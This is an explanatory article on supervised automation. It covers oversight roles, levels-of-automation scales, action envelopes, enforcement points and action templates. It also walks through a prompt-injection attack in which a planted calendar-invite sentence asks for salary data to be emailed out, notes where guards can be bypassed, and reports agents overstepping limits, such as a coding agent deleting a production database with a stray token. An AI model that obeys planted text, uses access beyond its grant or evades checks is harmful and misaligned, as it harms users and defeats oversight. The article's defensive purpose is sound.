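# Supervised automation: what defines systems that act under human oversight, and how to test for it

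## What supervised automation means

In supervised automation, a system carries out actions itself, within limits set in advance by people who monitor it and can stop or correct it. It lies between manual operation, where a person decides on and performs each action, and full autonomy, where no person can approve, veto or correct the system's actions in time. Cruise control is a simple example. The driver sets a speed, the car controls the throttle, and the driver can turn the system off by tapping the brake. Power plants and aircraft use more complex versions. AI agents have made the subject pressing again. These are programs built on language models that pursue a goal by taking actions on a computer, such as editing files or running commands.

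"Supervised automation" has no settled official definition. Engineers, security specialists and software companies use several other names for much the same arrangement, and they sometimes use the same name for quite different arrangements.

### Manual operation, automation and autonomy

Manual work usually involves machines. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) counts an action as manual if a person performs it, even when a machine supplies the information. Some such allowance seems unavoidable. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) considers a stricter lowest level, with no tools at all, but finds it virtually impossible in practice because even a text editor is a tool.

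A system is automated when the machine itself acts. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines automation in its glossary as a device that "performs functions independently, without continuous input from an operator". It also quotes an older definition, in which automation is a machine carrying out a function that a person used to perform. Under the older definition, what counts as automation changes over time. For example, few people would now call an elevator without an attendant automated.

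Autonomy is harder to define because it has two meanings. The National Academies treat it as a capability, so an autonomous system is one that can respond to situations its designers neither programmed nor anticipated. In arguments about oversight, the word more often describes the absence of people. A system can be autonomous in one sense and not the other. A timer that cuts the power to an empty building at midnight has no intelligence, but nobody is there to stop it. A very capable AI agent may improvise a solution to a new problem while an engineer watches every step. Supervision concerns the second meaning, so full autonomy here means that a system selects and executes actions with no person positioned to approve, veto or correct them in time.

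### In, on and out of the loop

People's role in overseeing an automated system is usually described in terms of a loop. A person in the loop approves each action. A person on the loop monitors the system and can intervene. When people are out of the loop, the system acts without anyone approving its actions or monitoring it to intervene.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the spatial picture obscures more than it reveals, and replace it with a causal distinction. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a result without that person's contribution; they call this a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its result by default and the person can prevent, change or override it; they call this a switch. One way to apply the distinction is to ask what would happen if the person fell asleep, since a system with a gate would halt and a system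 with a switch would carry on.

If a signature is mandatory, the action cannot proceed without the signer, even one who signs everything unread. But someone who watches an on-the-loop system and lets an action pass makes no causal difference to that action. Baum and Laux add that the watching still has value, because the watcher would have vetoed a faulty action.

A person's position can also differ from one action to the next. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for route choice. For emergency braking, a person can at most adjust the settings beforehand. Baum and Laux count setting limits in advance as a form of on-the-loop control, along with live monitoring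 and periodic review of logs. Supervised automation, as defined above, needs both advance limits and live monitoring. With only a weekly audit, nobody could stop an action under way.

Other sources define these terms differently. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a human in the loop influences "most or all decisions", which is weaker than a gate. The National Academies reserve "on-the-loop control" for systems so fast or so busy that nobody expects people to intervene before an error occurs; people can only switch the automation off or change its behavior afterward. They use "out-of-the-loop" for a psychological condition in which an operator has become slow to notice and understand problems, which can happen even to someone whose job is to be on the loop.

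### Four proposed properties

The definition leaves open what the limits look like and what happens at their edge. Four properties are the usual candidates for filling it in:

- Bounded scope means that the system has an explicit action envelope (the full set of actions, targets, amounts and conditions within which it may act without approval) and that something enforces this envelope instead of merely requesting compliance.
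- Approved action templates are types of action that people have cleared in advance, with named parameters, allowed ranges and conditions for use.
- Escalation is the handing of a decision to a person because the case falls outside what the system may or can decide.
- Reversibility is the ability to restore an acceptable state after an action, within a stated time and at a stated cost.

No published definition of "supervised automation" seems to consist of exactly these four elements. Ghanem's "bounded autonomy" comes closest. An accountable person authorizes an action envelope ahead of time. Every action inside it must be reversible on a timescale the organization can tolerate, and the machine may take it at full speed, subject to a live veto and later audit. Actions outside the envelope need approval, and if there is no time to get it, the machine cannot take them. The scheme therefore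 includes bounded scope, reversibility and a form of escalation. Templates are less explicit, since Ghanem describes classes of actions but doesn't specify parameters and ranges. A similar, older idea is the "playbook" in human-factors research, which the National Academies describe as a set of "templates of behavior for automation". Ghanem's scheme is a design proposal, and Ghanem presents its central claims as hypotheses still to be tested.

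### A running example: alerts in a company network

Suppose a company runs an online shop. Its monitoring tools raise an alert when, for instance, one internet address tries hundreds of passwords, a service stops responding, or a server starts sending large amounts of data to an unknown destination. A response system can do three things. It can block a suspicious address for 30 minutes, after which the block ends automatically. It can restart a service. It can also isolate a production server, which means cutting a machine that handles live customer traffic off from the rest of the network.

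Mistakes with these actions vary widely in how much harm they do. Wrongly blocking an address locks one customer out for half an hour. A needless restart briefly interrupts a service and may lose work in progress. Isolating the wrong server can take the whole shop offline.

| Action | Manual operation | Supervised automation | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address for 30 minutes | An analyst reads the alert and enters the block | The system blocks at once; the analyst on duty sees the block and can lift it | The system blocks; nobody is watching |
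| Restart a service | An analyst restarts it | The system restarts it, at most once an hour; the analyst can halt further restarts | The system restarts it as often as its program dictates |
| Isolate a production server | An analyst weighs the evidence and cuts the connection | The system prepares the step and sends the evidence to the analyst, whose approval it needs | The system cuts the connection; staff find out afterward |

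Under supervision, the analyst is on the loop for blocks and restarts and in the loop for isolation. This split follows Ghanem, who would let a machine block a source by itself if the block expires automatically, but isolate a production host by itself only if automatic restoration exists and has been tested. This company has not run that test. *A Unified Framework for Human–AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), which concerns full-time security teams, similarly criticizes many existing schemes for treating autonomy as a fixed or on-off setting, although tasks vary widely in complexity and risk.

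The systems in the table's last two columns could run nearly the same software. If the company keeps the limits but stops staffing the night shift, its blocks and restarts become autonomous at night, though they are still supervised during the day.

### Origins in supervisory control

Engineers worked out this division of labor in the 1960s for controlling distant machines. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, so an operator on Earth who steers a mechanical arm there by hand has to move it a little, then stop and wait to see the result. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed giving the distant machine its own computer. A person on Earth would send it a goal and supervise, and the machine would handle the details without waiting for signals from Earth.

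The approach was also useful at short range. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, recalled that a remote arm sometimes has to react faster than its operator can, for example to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object. The name "supervisory control" came from an analogy with a boss who directs and monitors a human subordinate. By 1978, Sheridan and Verplank were applying the idea to underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which also introduced the field's best-known scale of automation levels.

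Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, recorded what became the standard account. One or more people set the initial conditions for, monitor, occasionally adjust and receive information from "a computer that itself closes a control loop". A control loop is the cycle of measuring, comparing with a target, acting and measuring again, as a thermostat does when it switches the heating on and off. In manual control the person is part of that cycle, whereas in supervisory control the computer completes it and the person handles goals and exceptions. Sheridan and Hennessy held that such a system can never be completely closed, because the supervisor must be able to set new subgoals. They also acknowledged that little was known about designing for this role, and called the profession "neophytes" at it.

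### Why AI agents have revived the idea

An AI agent fits the old pattern closely. According to a summary of Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a user who gives an agent goals also gives it room to decide how to pursue them. But the agent has a wider range of possible actions. A lunar arm could grip and lift, while an agent with access to a company's computers can do nearly anything that its access permits, including things nobody had in mind.

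Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, describes an April 2026 case at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it encountered mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The staging environment did not confine the agent, and the company lost its production database and backups.

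For some time, coding agents needed a person to approve every action, and this worked poorly. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, it also replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began making that check the default on most of its plans. Actions that pass the check now run without a prompt, and the program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

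Anthropic sells this product and gains from fewer interruptions. The testers were also not working on their own code, so 13.6% may understate the care people take with their own systems. The 97%, however, comes from ordinary use, and in the same data users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval. People do seem to exercise judgment when the question is large enough to deserve it. That favors the supervisory arrangement, in which people decide on goals and limits and leave individual steps to the machine.

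Users had already been moving toward supervised automation on their own. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users went from checking each action to approving actions automatically, and interrupted more often when something looked wrong. The Decoder, covering the same study, reports that new users let about 20% of sessions run fully on automatic approval, but by its reading interruptions did not become much more frequent. Whether people monitor well once they stop approving each action is a separate and serious problem.

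### Other names for the same thing

The most common alternative term is "supervised autonomy", which roboticists use fairly consistently. Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, places it between teleoperation, where a person controls every movement, and full autonomy. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) similarly places it above control shared between surgeon and robot. The robot executes surgical tasks with some autonomy while a surgeon supervises. Carmakers have shortened the term to "supervised". *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes Tesla's "FSD Supervised" as a system in which the car performs the entire driving task while the driver watches the road, ready to take over instantly.

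Writers on AI agents tend to prefer "bounded autonomy", which emphasizes the limits on the agent. Ghanem uses the term, as does *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which applies it to specifications of what an agent may do without approval. "Human on the loop" emphasizes the person instead, and *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026) equates it with supervisory control. "Human oversight" is broader than any of these terms. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues use it to include the work of developers who study a system's aggregate behavior over weeks and then retrain it.

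Elsewhere, "supervised" means approval in advance. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a "Supervised mode" in the coding tool Kiro in which a person reviews each action before it takes effect. NHIMG's trade glossary, a weaker source but a fair sample of vendor usage, uses "supervised autonomy" for human approval of high-impact steps. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses both meanings. It defines supervised autonomy as an operator monitoring a system's decisions and bypassing them in case of disagreement, but one of its examples is a doctor who reviews a machine's diagnosis and must then make the final decision.

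## Where the category begins and ends

Supervised automation lies between systems that do so little that a person is still doing the task and systems that give people so little chance to step in that supervision is only nominal. Engineers have sorted the steps between these extremes into levels since the 1950s. Their scales are fairly similar in the middle but differ more at the edges, especially in how they classify systems that ask permission for every action.

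### Six scales

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale has ten levels describing how a person and a computer share a decision. Up to level 4, the computer at most offers options or recommends one, and the person decides. At level 5, it carries out its choice if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At level 7, it acts first and always reports afterward. At level 8, it reports only if the person asks, at level 9 only if its own program calls for a report, and at level 10 it runs everything without regard to the person.

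*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each stage can have its own degree of automation. The online shop's monitoring tools, for example, might gather and analyze alerts with no human help while an analyst chooses and performs every response.

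The best-known scale outside research is the one for cars, which the engineers' association SAE International sets out in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises. From Level 3 up, the system performs the complete driving task, only under certain conditions at Levels 3 and 4 and everywhere at Level 5. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking notes that SAE's chart uses one color for the levels that require human supervision and another for those that don't, with the change between Levels 2 and 3.

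Recent scales for AI agents focus more on what the person does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names its five levels after the user's role. An operator calls on the agent or approves its actions. A collaborator shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any point. A consultant gives feedback and can pause the agent. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

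Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose five "allowed" levels for use at ExxonMobil, where they work. At A1 an agent runs one bounded task when a person calls it, much like any other tool. At A2 it gives advice. At A3 it carries out multi-step work under supervision. At A4 it pursues a goal within constraints people set at the start, and nobody oversees the steps. At A5 the organization also gives it authority to make decisions. Ghanem's five levels for security work, L0 to L4, are manual, advisory, approved, bounded and fully autonomous.

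The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) points out that one carmaking scale has a human ready to take over at Level 3, while a shipping scale does not. The table below therefore aligns the six scales by what people do at each level. The bold column is the middle band.

| Scale | A person acts | A person approves each action | **Supervised automation** | No live supervision |
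|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1–4 | 5 | **6, and 7 if the report comes in time to correct the action** | 7 if the report comes too late; 8–10 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Machine may gather, analyze and suggest | Machine carries out the action after approval | **Machine chooses and carries out the action; a person can veto it** | Machine chooses and carries out the action; no veto |
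| SAE International | 0 | No equivalent | **1–2** | 3–5, though at 3 a person must take over on request |
| Feng and colleagues | L1, if the agent only suggests | L1, if the agent acts on approval | **L2–L3, and L4 if the user keeps watching** | L4 if the user doesn't; L5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | A1–A2 | A3 with approval | **A3 without approval** | A4–A5 |
| Ghanem | L0–L1 | L2 | **L3** | L4 |

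The alignment is approximate, and similar names can mislead. Feng and colleagues' "approver" signs off only on consequential steps and otherwise leaves the agent alone, although the name suggests someone who approves each action. Approval before every action belongs to their lowest level, where the user is an "operator".

### Systems that only recommend

A system that only recommends is outside the category because it doesn't execute anything. SAE International's taxonomy for cars likewise leaves out systems that only inform, alert or warn, such as a light that warns of a car in the blind spot, because they neither automate any of the driving nor change the driver's role in it.

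Such a system may still automate a great deal. ExxonMobil's engineers review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year from oil and gas operations. Zheng and colleagues describe an AI system that searches those reports, reads engineering drawings, runs equipment-sizing calculations and recommends what to do. It automates the first two of the four stages and much of the third. But an engineer makes every consequential decision and carries it out, so Zheng and colleagues place the system at A2.

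An analyst who pastes every recommended command into a terminal without reading it has in effect let the recommender run the network. It still makes more sense to call this manual operation done badly than supervised automation. The problem is how the person decides, and the tools of supervision don't address that, because there is no machine action to veto and no action envelope to enforce. Porter and colleagues do rate a system that directs human decisions as more independent than one that only informs them, and Zheng and colleagues accept that bad advice can degrade the decisions people make.

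### Approval of every action

Suppose the shop's system drafts a command to block an address. In one version, the analyst copies the command and runs it; in another, the analyst clicks "approve" and the system runs it. The analyst's effort is nearly the same in both. Sources disagree about whether running the command after approval is enough to place the system in the category.

Zheng and colleagues count a system that acts on approval as supervised. An action qualifies for A3 if a person approves it, if someone can reverse it to a previous step, or if the agent takes it without approval but with some mitigation in place. Their reason is that at this level "failures become actions rather than advice". In practice, a system that acts on approval must also already hold the access it needs, so a careless click or a bug in the approval step takes effect immediately. Amazon uses the term the same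 way for Kiro's "Supervised mode".

Ghanem separates approval (L2) from supervision within preset limits (L3), and thinks most disputes about "human oversight" are about which of the two people mean. One reason to separate them is that someone who approves actions has to know the task well and have enough time for each item, whereas someone who supervises a running system needs a view of the whole pipeline. Another is that some attacks do their damage before anyone can answer a prompt. Ghanem also argues that frequent approvals make people complacent, so checking a sample of actions from a well-bounded system would catch more errors than approving all of them. The claim about sampling is an inference from research on complacency and has not been tested directly, though it fits the experiment in which testers of Anthropic's coding agent let most dangerous commands through.

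Feng and colleagues are closer to Ghanem. They define autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

The scales differ partly because they have different purposes. Zheng and colleagues want a company to settle how much accountability it will accept for an agent, so it matters a great deal whether the agent can execute actions. Ghanem wants to know where human attention does the most good. Ghanem's line works better for the definition of supervised automation used here. A system that needs approval for every action has an empty action envelope, with nothing for preset limits to govern, so it falls just below the category.

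This does not exclude systems that act without asking within a real envelope and ask about everything else, as the shop's response system does.

### Reports after the fact

The hard case at the category's upper edge is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts and then always tells someone. The shop's 30-minute block works this way, but the analyst can lift it within a minute or two, before it has done much harm. A payment system that sends money abroad and then notifies the accountant is also at level 7, but if nobody can recall the transfer, the notification comes too late for anyone to correct it. Whether a person can correct the action in time matters more here than whether the system reports it.

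It also helps to separate watching from stepping in, as Porter and colleagues do. They score a system's independence from intervention and its independence from oversight on two different scales, because a system may almost never need help and still need frequent monitoring, for example to satisfy a law. Their oversight scale runs as follows:

- 0: people monitor the system continuously while it operates.
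- 1: people check it regularly while it operates.
- 2: people check it only in exceptional circumstances, typically when the system itself prompts them.
- 3: people assess the results at the end of each mission.
- 4: people audit it regularly in retrospect.
- 5: people audit it only to investigate accidents and incidents.

To count as supervised automation, a system must score low on this scale, whatever it scores on intervention. Levels 0 and 1 clearly qualify, at least if the checks are frequent enough for the actions in question. Level 2 is doubtful because it relies on the system to detect its own problems. At level 3 and above, the review comes too late to affect the mission it covers, unless the results have no outside effect until then. A coding agent that works on a separate copy of the software, which a person inspects before release, would be an exception because the final review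 can still block its changes.

Feng and colleagues call their L5 agents fully autonomous even though the user has an off-switch, because the user can't give the agent any input or change its course. But a person who can stop a system has some control over it. If someone followed the logs live and could press the switch before harm occurred, and if the agent worked within enforced limits, that person would be an overseer in the sense used here, though a poorly equipped one. L5 guarantees neither condition, and the logs may go unread for weeks.

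SAE's Level 3 presents a different difficulty, since the person need not watch the road but must take over when the car signals. Being on call in this way demands less of the person than monitoring does. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021) lists, among the chief changes in that year's revision, clearer language on the difference between Levels 3 and 4 and terms for people who support a vehicle remotely.

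The word "autonomous" does not reliably mark the upper edge either, because some systems described that way are supervised automation. Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, use the word even for systems that humans may supervise, intervening to prevent undesired consequences. They contrast autonomous systems with rule-based automation, in which people define every possible decision beforehand.

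### One system at several levels

Systems often operate at more than one level, although the discussion so far assumes just one. Ghanem thinks "should the tester be autonomous?" is the wrong question about AI that looks for security flaws, because testing includes very different actions. Such a system could send a program random inputs in an isolated environment at L4, with nobody watching. It could attack an isolated copy of the company's systems at L3, with a person able to halt it. Against the live systems, it should stay at L2, with explicit approval for each target. A single level for all three activities would be either too strict for the first or too loose for the last.

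Dumas and colleagues find a similar mixture in office work, and they replace the line from manual to automated with a triangle whose corners are human, rule-based and agentic execution. They also distinguish who performs each activity from who directs the overall process. For example, an investigation run by a detective is human-directed even if a rule-based program searches criminal records and an AI agent looks for patterns in digital evidence.

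A level of automation applies primarily to a class of action, and to a whole system only by extension. A reasonable rule is that a system counts as supervised automation only if someone can stop or correct, in time, every consequential action it takes without asking. How many exceptions to allow, such as a car's emergency braking, is a matter of judgment.

Another response is to replace the single scale with a description of each system along several dimensions. Porter and colleagues use eight, including how varied the surroundings are and how far the system's behavior follows explicit rules. Six levels on each dimension give about 1.7 million possible profiles (6⁸). Porter and colleagues cite the carmakers' unofficial labels "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" as a sign that a single scale makes too few distinctions. But a single scale is more convenient to use. Zheng and colleagues keep to five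 levels partly because lawyers and risk managers have to apply them along with engineers.

Neither approach predicts how well people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with the researcher Kaber that existing models of automation levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A level specifies who is supposed to do what, but the overseer may not manage to do their part.

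### What a system can do and what it may do

Many scales also combine what a system can do with what it is allowed to do, though an organization can decide these separately. A person may be able to sign a contract and still need a manager's permission. Zheng and colleagues think AI agents need the same distinction, so they add a second scale, C1 to C5, for capability. C1 covers simple tools such as a model that recognizes patterns, C3 agents can complete tasks that people define, and C5 agents could run an entire operation. Capability sets the highest level allowed, and reviewers lower it if necessary until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the system needs a redesign.

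The main example is an ExxonMobil agent that repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Asked to "find and fix data gaps", it locates the gaps, searches logs for the cause and starts a job to fill in the missing data. Its component agents each rate C3, but the whole system rates C4 because together they can plan and carry out work toward an open-ended goal. ExxonMobil could therefore consider running it at A4, but runs it at A3 because an unchecked repair job can corrupt other data downstream or waste a lot of computing power. A person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them.

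The advisory system for oil fields shows the same gap one step lower. Zheng and colleagues rate it C3 but allow it only A2, since nobody can independently verify its conclusions or undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The data agent has neither problem. These cases illustrate the distinction well, but they don't show that applying it makes systems safer. Zheng and colleagues leave evaluation of the framework to future work.

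Surgery supplied earlier examples. When *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* appeared in 2017, the da Vinci robot, which surgeons steer from a console, could technically move by itself but was not approved to. With the MAKO system for bone surgery, the surgeon moves the cutting tool and the robot keeps it within a safe region. According to the same work, there was little technological reason for the surgeon to hold the tool, and the arrangement had more to do with what the US Food and Drug Administration considered safe to hand over to a computer.

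We can't tell from capability alone whether a system is supervised. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper on who should pay when agents cause harm, similarly ties risk to the setting and the user's control as well as to the agent's abilities. Feng and colleagues also insist that autonomy is a design decision, but the evaluation they propose measures what an agent can do alone. It rates an agent L5 if the agent passes a set of tasks with no help from a user. The same agent might need permission for every step once a company deploys it.

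### Four boundary cases

A thermostat switches the heating automatically within a range someone has chosen. When people are home, it qualifies as supervised automation because they notice a cold room and can change the setting. The same device is fully autonomous in an empty house in January, where nobody may notice a fault until the pipes have burst. Its lack of intelligence doesn't affect this classification. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which is lower when a system has few tools. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

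An **aircraft autopilot** in cruise is the clearest example of the category. The crew selects an altitude and a course, the autopilot moves the controls to hold them, and trained pilots watch the instruments and can disconnect it at once. Porter and colleagues mention that "Autopilot" has also been a label for a Level 2 car system, and that such marketing makes users think a system is safer than it is. The car system also belongs to the category, but an ordinary driver supervises it.

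A **spam filter** is harder to place. It moves suspicious messages to the junk folder without telling the user, who finds out only by looking there. This corresponds to level 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Someone who checks the folder every morning can recover a misfiled invoice, and so supervises the filter to some extent, at least for mail that can wait a day. For the many people who never look, the filter is fully autonomous. Full autonomy isn't necessarily a defect. Ghanem would let a machine rank security alerts and remove duplicates at L4, since this changes nothing on the network.

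An **agent approved once at launch** matters most for current AI. A person sets a goal and some guardrails and approves the plan, and the agent then works alone for hours. This is Zheng and colleagues' A4. People remain available if the agent asks for help, but they don't oversee its steps, some of which may be irreversible. Whoever approved the plan might have caught a badly chosen goal, but can't catch a problem that first arises halfway through. Feng and colleagues' approver can partly remedy this by naming in advance the actions that will need fresh approval, such as anything that involves a login. The agent has to recognize for itself any consequential actions that nobody thought to list, which Feng and colleagues regard as an open problem.

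Approval at launch sets limits on an agent but isn't supervision, so the agent is in the category only if someone also watches it and can interrupt it. The CyberKnife, a robot that treats tumors with radiation, has both limits and supervision. The surgeon adjusts the treatment plan before the robot starts, then stays to make sure the robot carries it out safely.

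## Bounded scope and approved action templates

An overseer can't weigh every action of a system that acts without asking, so much of the control has to come from limits that people set beforehand. Whether an action is acceptable depends on the situation, and often on what the system has already done that day, so a list of allowed actions such as "may restart services" isn't enough. For example, restarting the checkout service is routine at four in the morning but loses orders during a sale.

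### Situations, actions and running totals

A more exact definition treats scope as a set of permitted situation-action pairs. Let S be the set of situations the system can encounter and A the set of actions it can take, each specified with its target and settings. The action envelope E is a subset of S × A, and the system may take action a in situation s only if (s, a) belongs to E.

Each pair covers only one action, so the definition also needs running totals. People set a budget and a time window for each quantity they care about, such as blocks placed, money spent or machines affected. The system may act only if the total for that window, including the new action, stays within the budget. Pairs could impose the same limits if each situation included the system's whole history, but a person can check "at most 20 blocks an hour" much more easily than the huge set of pairs this would require.

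Limiting the total number of actions also caps the damage from repeated errors. Suppose the online shop's response system may place at most 20 blocks in any hour, each lasting 30 minutes. Even if every block is a mistake, no more than 20 addresses are blocked at once, and a full day of errors causes at most 24 × 20 × 0.5 = 240 address-hours of lost access. Without the limit, one faulty alert rule could lock out every customer within minutes. More than 20 customers could still lose access at once, because many can share an address.

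SAE International's taxonomy for self-driving cars has a similar concept, the "operational design domain", which is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. The domain limits the situations in which a car drives itself. Within those limits, the car may steer, brake and change lanes as traffic requires, without a list of approved maneuvers. This is workable because driving involves a small and familiar set of actions. An agent that can run any command has an enormous set, so it needs limits on what it does as well as on where it works.

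A design domain describes where a system is built to work, while an action envelope describes what people permit it to do. A company may permit much less than the system can handle, as ExxonMobil does with its data-repair agent.

### Limits in instructions and limits outside the model

Only limits that hold regardless of what the model decides count toward bounded scope. For example, withholding an agent's credentials for the production server counts, but telling the agent never to touch that server does not, because the instruction works only if the model follows it.

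Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, make the same distinction after reviewing 89 sources. They use the term "policy enforcement point" for a place where an independent program can refuse or change an action before it takes effect, and they hold that neither a prompt nor a model's training can be one. A trained model follows its instructions with some probability, and nobody can verify that it will do so for every input an attacker might devise. It also leaves no record that anyone checked a rule. They still see value in such training, because a model that proposes fewer forbidden actions leaves less for the outer checks to catch.

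In 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that the instructions in the first three described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left the connection open, so nothing enforced the limit the testers had assumed.

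Companies can also enforce the wrong thing. Some approve a broad tool or account before work starts, when nobody knows which calls the system will make. Others reduce the number of tools but leave the remaining ones with broad permissions. Still others rely on reviewing logs afterward, but Surapani and colleagues note that this can't prevent an irreversible side effect.

### How an enforcement point checks a tool call

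A language model acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Another program executes the request, and a check can run before it does. The check needs to establish whom the agent is acting for, the requested operation, its target and arguments, and whether the task's scope currently covers the request. It should also identify the request's provenance, which is the content that led the model to make it.

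Surapani and colleagues work through an example in which an attacker hides a sentence in a meeting invitation, asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside email address. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, works because a model may treat text it reads as an instruction.

1. The user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings. The system records a scope for this task that covers reading that week's calendar and nothing else.
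2. The model asks to list the calendar entries. The request is in scope and comes from the user's own instruction, so the enforcement point allows it.
3. The entries come back, including the invitation with the planted sentence. The system labels their content as untrusted.
4. The model follows the planted sentence and asks to look up the salary. The enforcement point refuses, because the personnel system is outside the scope and untrusted content led to the request.
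5. The model asks to email the outside address. The enforcement point refuses again, since the task never included permission to send anything.
6. The enforcement point records its decision and the rule it applied, in a log designed to reveal tampering.
7. The user can read what happened and confirm the refusal, approve the action once or narrow the scope.

The scope alone is enough to stop both requests, even if nobody recognizes the planted sentence as an attack. The provenance labels matter more when the task includes permission to send email, but systems that track them through a model's work exist mainly as research prototypes.

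The result also depends on where the check runs. A guard next to the model can inspect the email tool's name and arguments, but it misses the call if a sub-agent contacts the tool directly. A wrapper around the tool reliably detects the outside recipient but can't distinguish this message from one the user wanted. A gateway at the email service receives a valid credential and must either block all outside mail or let this message through. The program that coordinates the agents can detect that a calendar invitation prompted the request, but it can't stop calls that bypass it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks.

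In the PocketOS deletion, the coding agent used a stray access token, so its request might never have passed through a check on its assigned tools. A check at the storage service would have been more likely to stop it. The shop's 30-minute blocks are easier to control because every block must pass through the firewall and the relevant facts are mostly addresses and counts.

A check can also attach conditions to an approval. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) at the software company SuperAgentX AI propose that each check return a decision and a set of duties, such as getting a person's approval or writing an audit record.

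### A template as a contract

An envelope can be long and hard to review as a whole. Action templates break it into pieces that a person can read and approve one at a time. Each template works like a contract in programming, which specifies the result a routine must produce if certain conditions hold beforehand. Each template needs preconditions, parameters with allowed ranges, an expected result, an undo step and an expiry date.

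Here is a full template for the shop's 30-minute block, with invented numbers.

| Part of the contract | Block one address for 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Interrupt password guessing from a single internet address |
| Preconditions | The address has produced at least 100 failed logins in 10 minutes, spread over at least 20 accounts |
| | No more than three accounts have logged in successfully from it in the past day |
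| | It is not on the protected list (payment provider, company offices, monitoring services) |
| | An analyst is on duty and can see new blocks |
| Parameters | Address: exactly one, with no ranges or wildcards |
| | Duration: 30 minutes, fixed |
| | Place: the shop's outer firewall, incoming traffic only |
| Running totals | At most 20 blocks in any hour, and at most two a day for the same address |
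| Expected result | Within one minute, the firewall shows one new rule with the correct end time, and login attempts from the address stop |
| If the result differs | The system does not retry; it alerts the analyst |
| Undo step | The analyst deletes the rule; otherwise the firewall deletes it after 30 minutes, even if the response system has crashed |
| Expiry | 90 days after approval, or at once if the login system, the firewall software or this procedure changes |
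| Approval | Head of security, by name, with date and version number |

The 20-account requirement distinguishes an attack from a customer who has forgotten a password. The limit on successful logins is there because many legitimate users may share an address. Requiring an analyst on duty keeps the block from becoming fully autonomous at night.

In *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026) present a system they built for schools and universities. It checks its list of protected addresses when an alert arrives and again just before acting, in case someone has added the target address in between. It also records approval separately from the result, because an approved block can still fail if the firewall returns an error. The shop's system should likewise confirm that the rule exists before it reports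 success.

### Standard changes and incident playbooks

IT departments have long approved types of action in advance. ITIL, a widely used set of guidance on running IT services, distinguishes standard changes from normal ones. A normal change, such as moving a database to new hardware, needs its own assessment and approval. A standard change is a low-risk, well-understood and documented procedure, such as replacing a failed disk, that staff can carry out without further approval. The full risk assessment takes place when someone first writes the procedure and again if it changes.

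This is a good precedent for templates, but people carry out most of these procedures and use some judgment. If the label on a disk doesn't match the work order, a technician will probably stop, even if no rule mentions labels. A conventional program stops only if someone has made a matching label a precondition. An AI agent might notice the mismatch, but nobody should approve a template on the assumption that it will.

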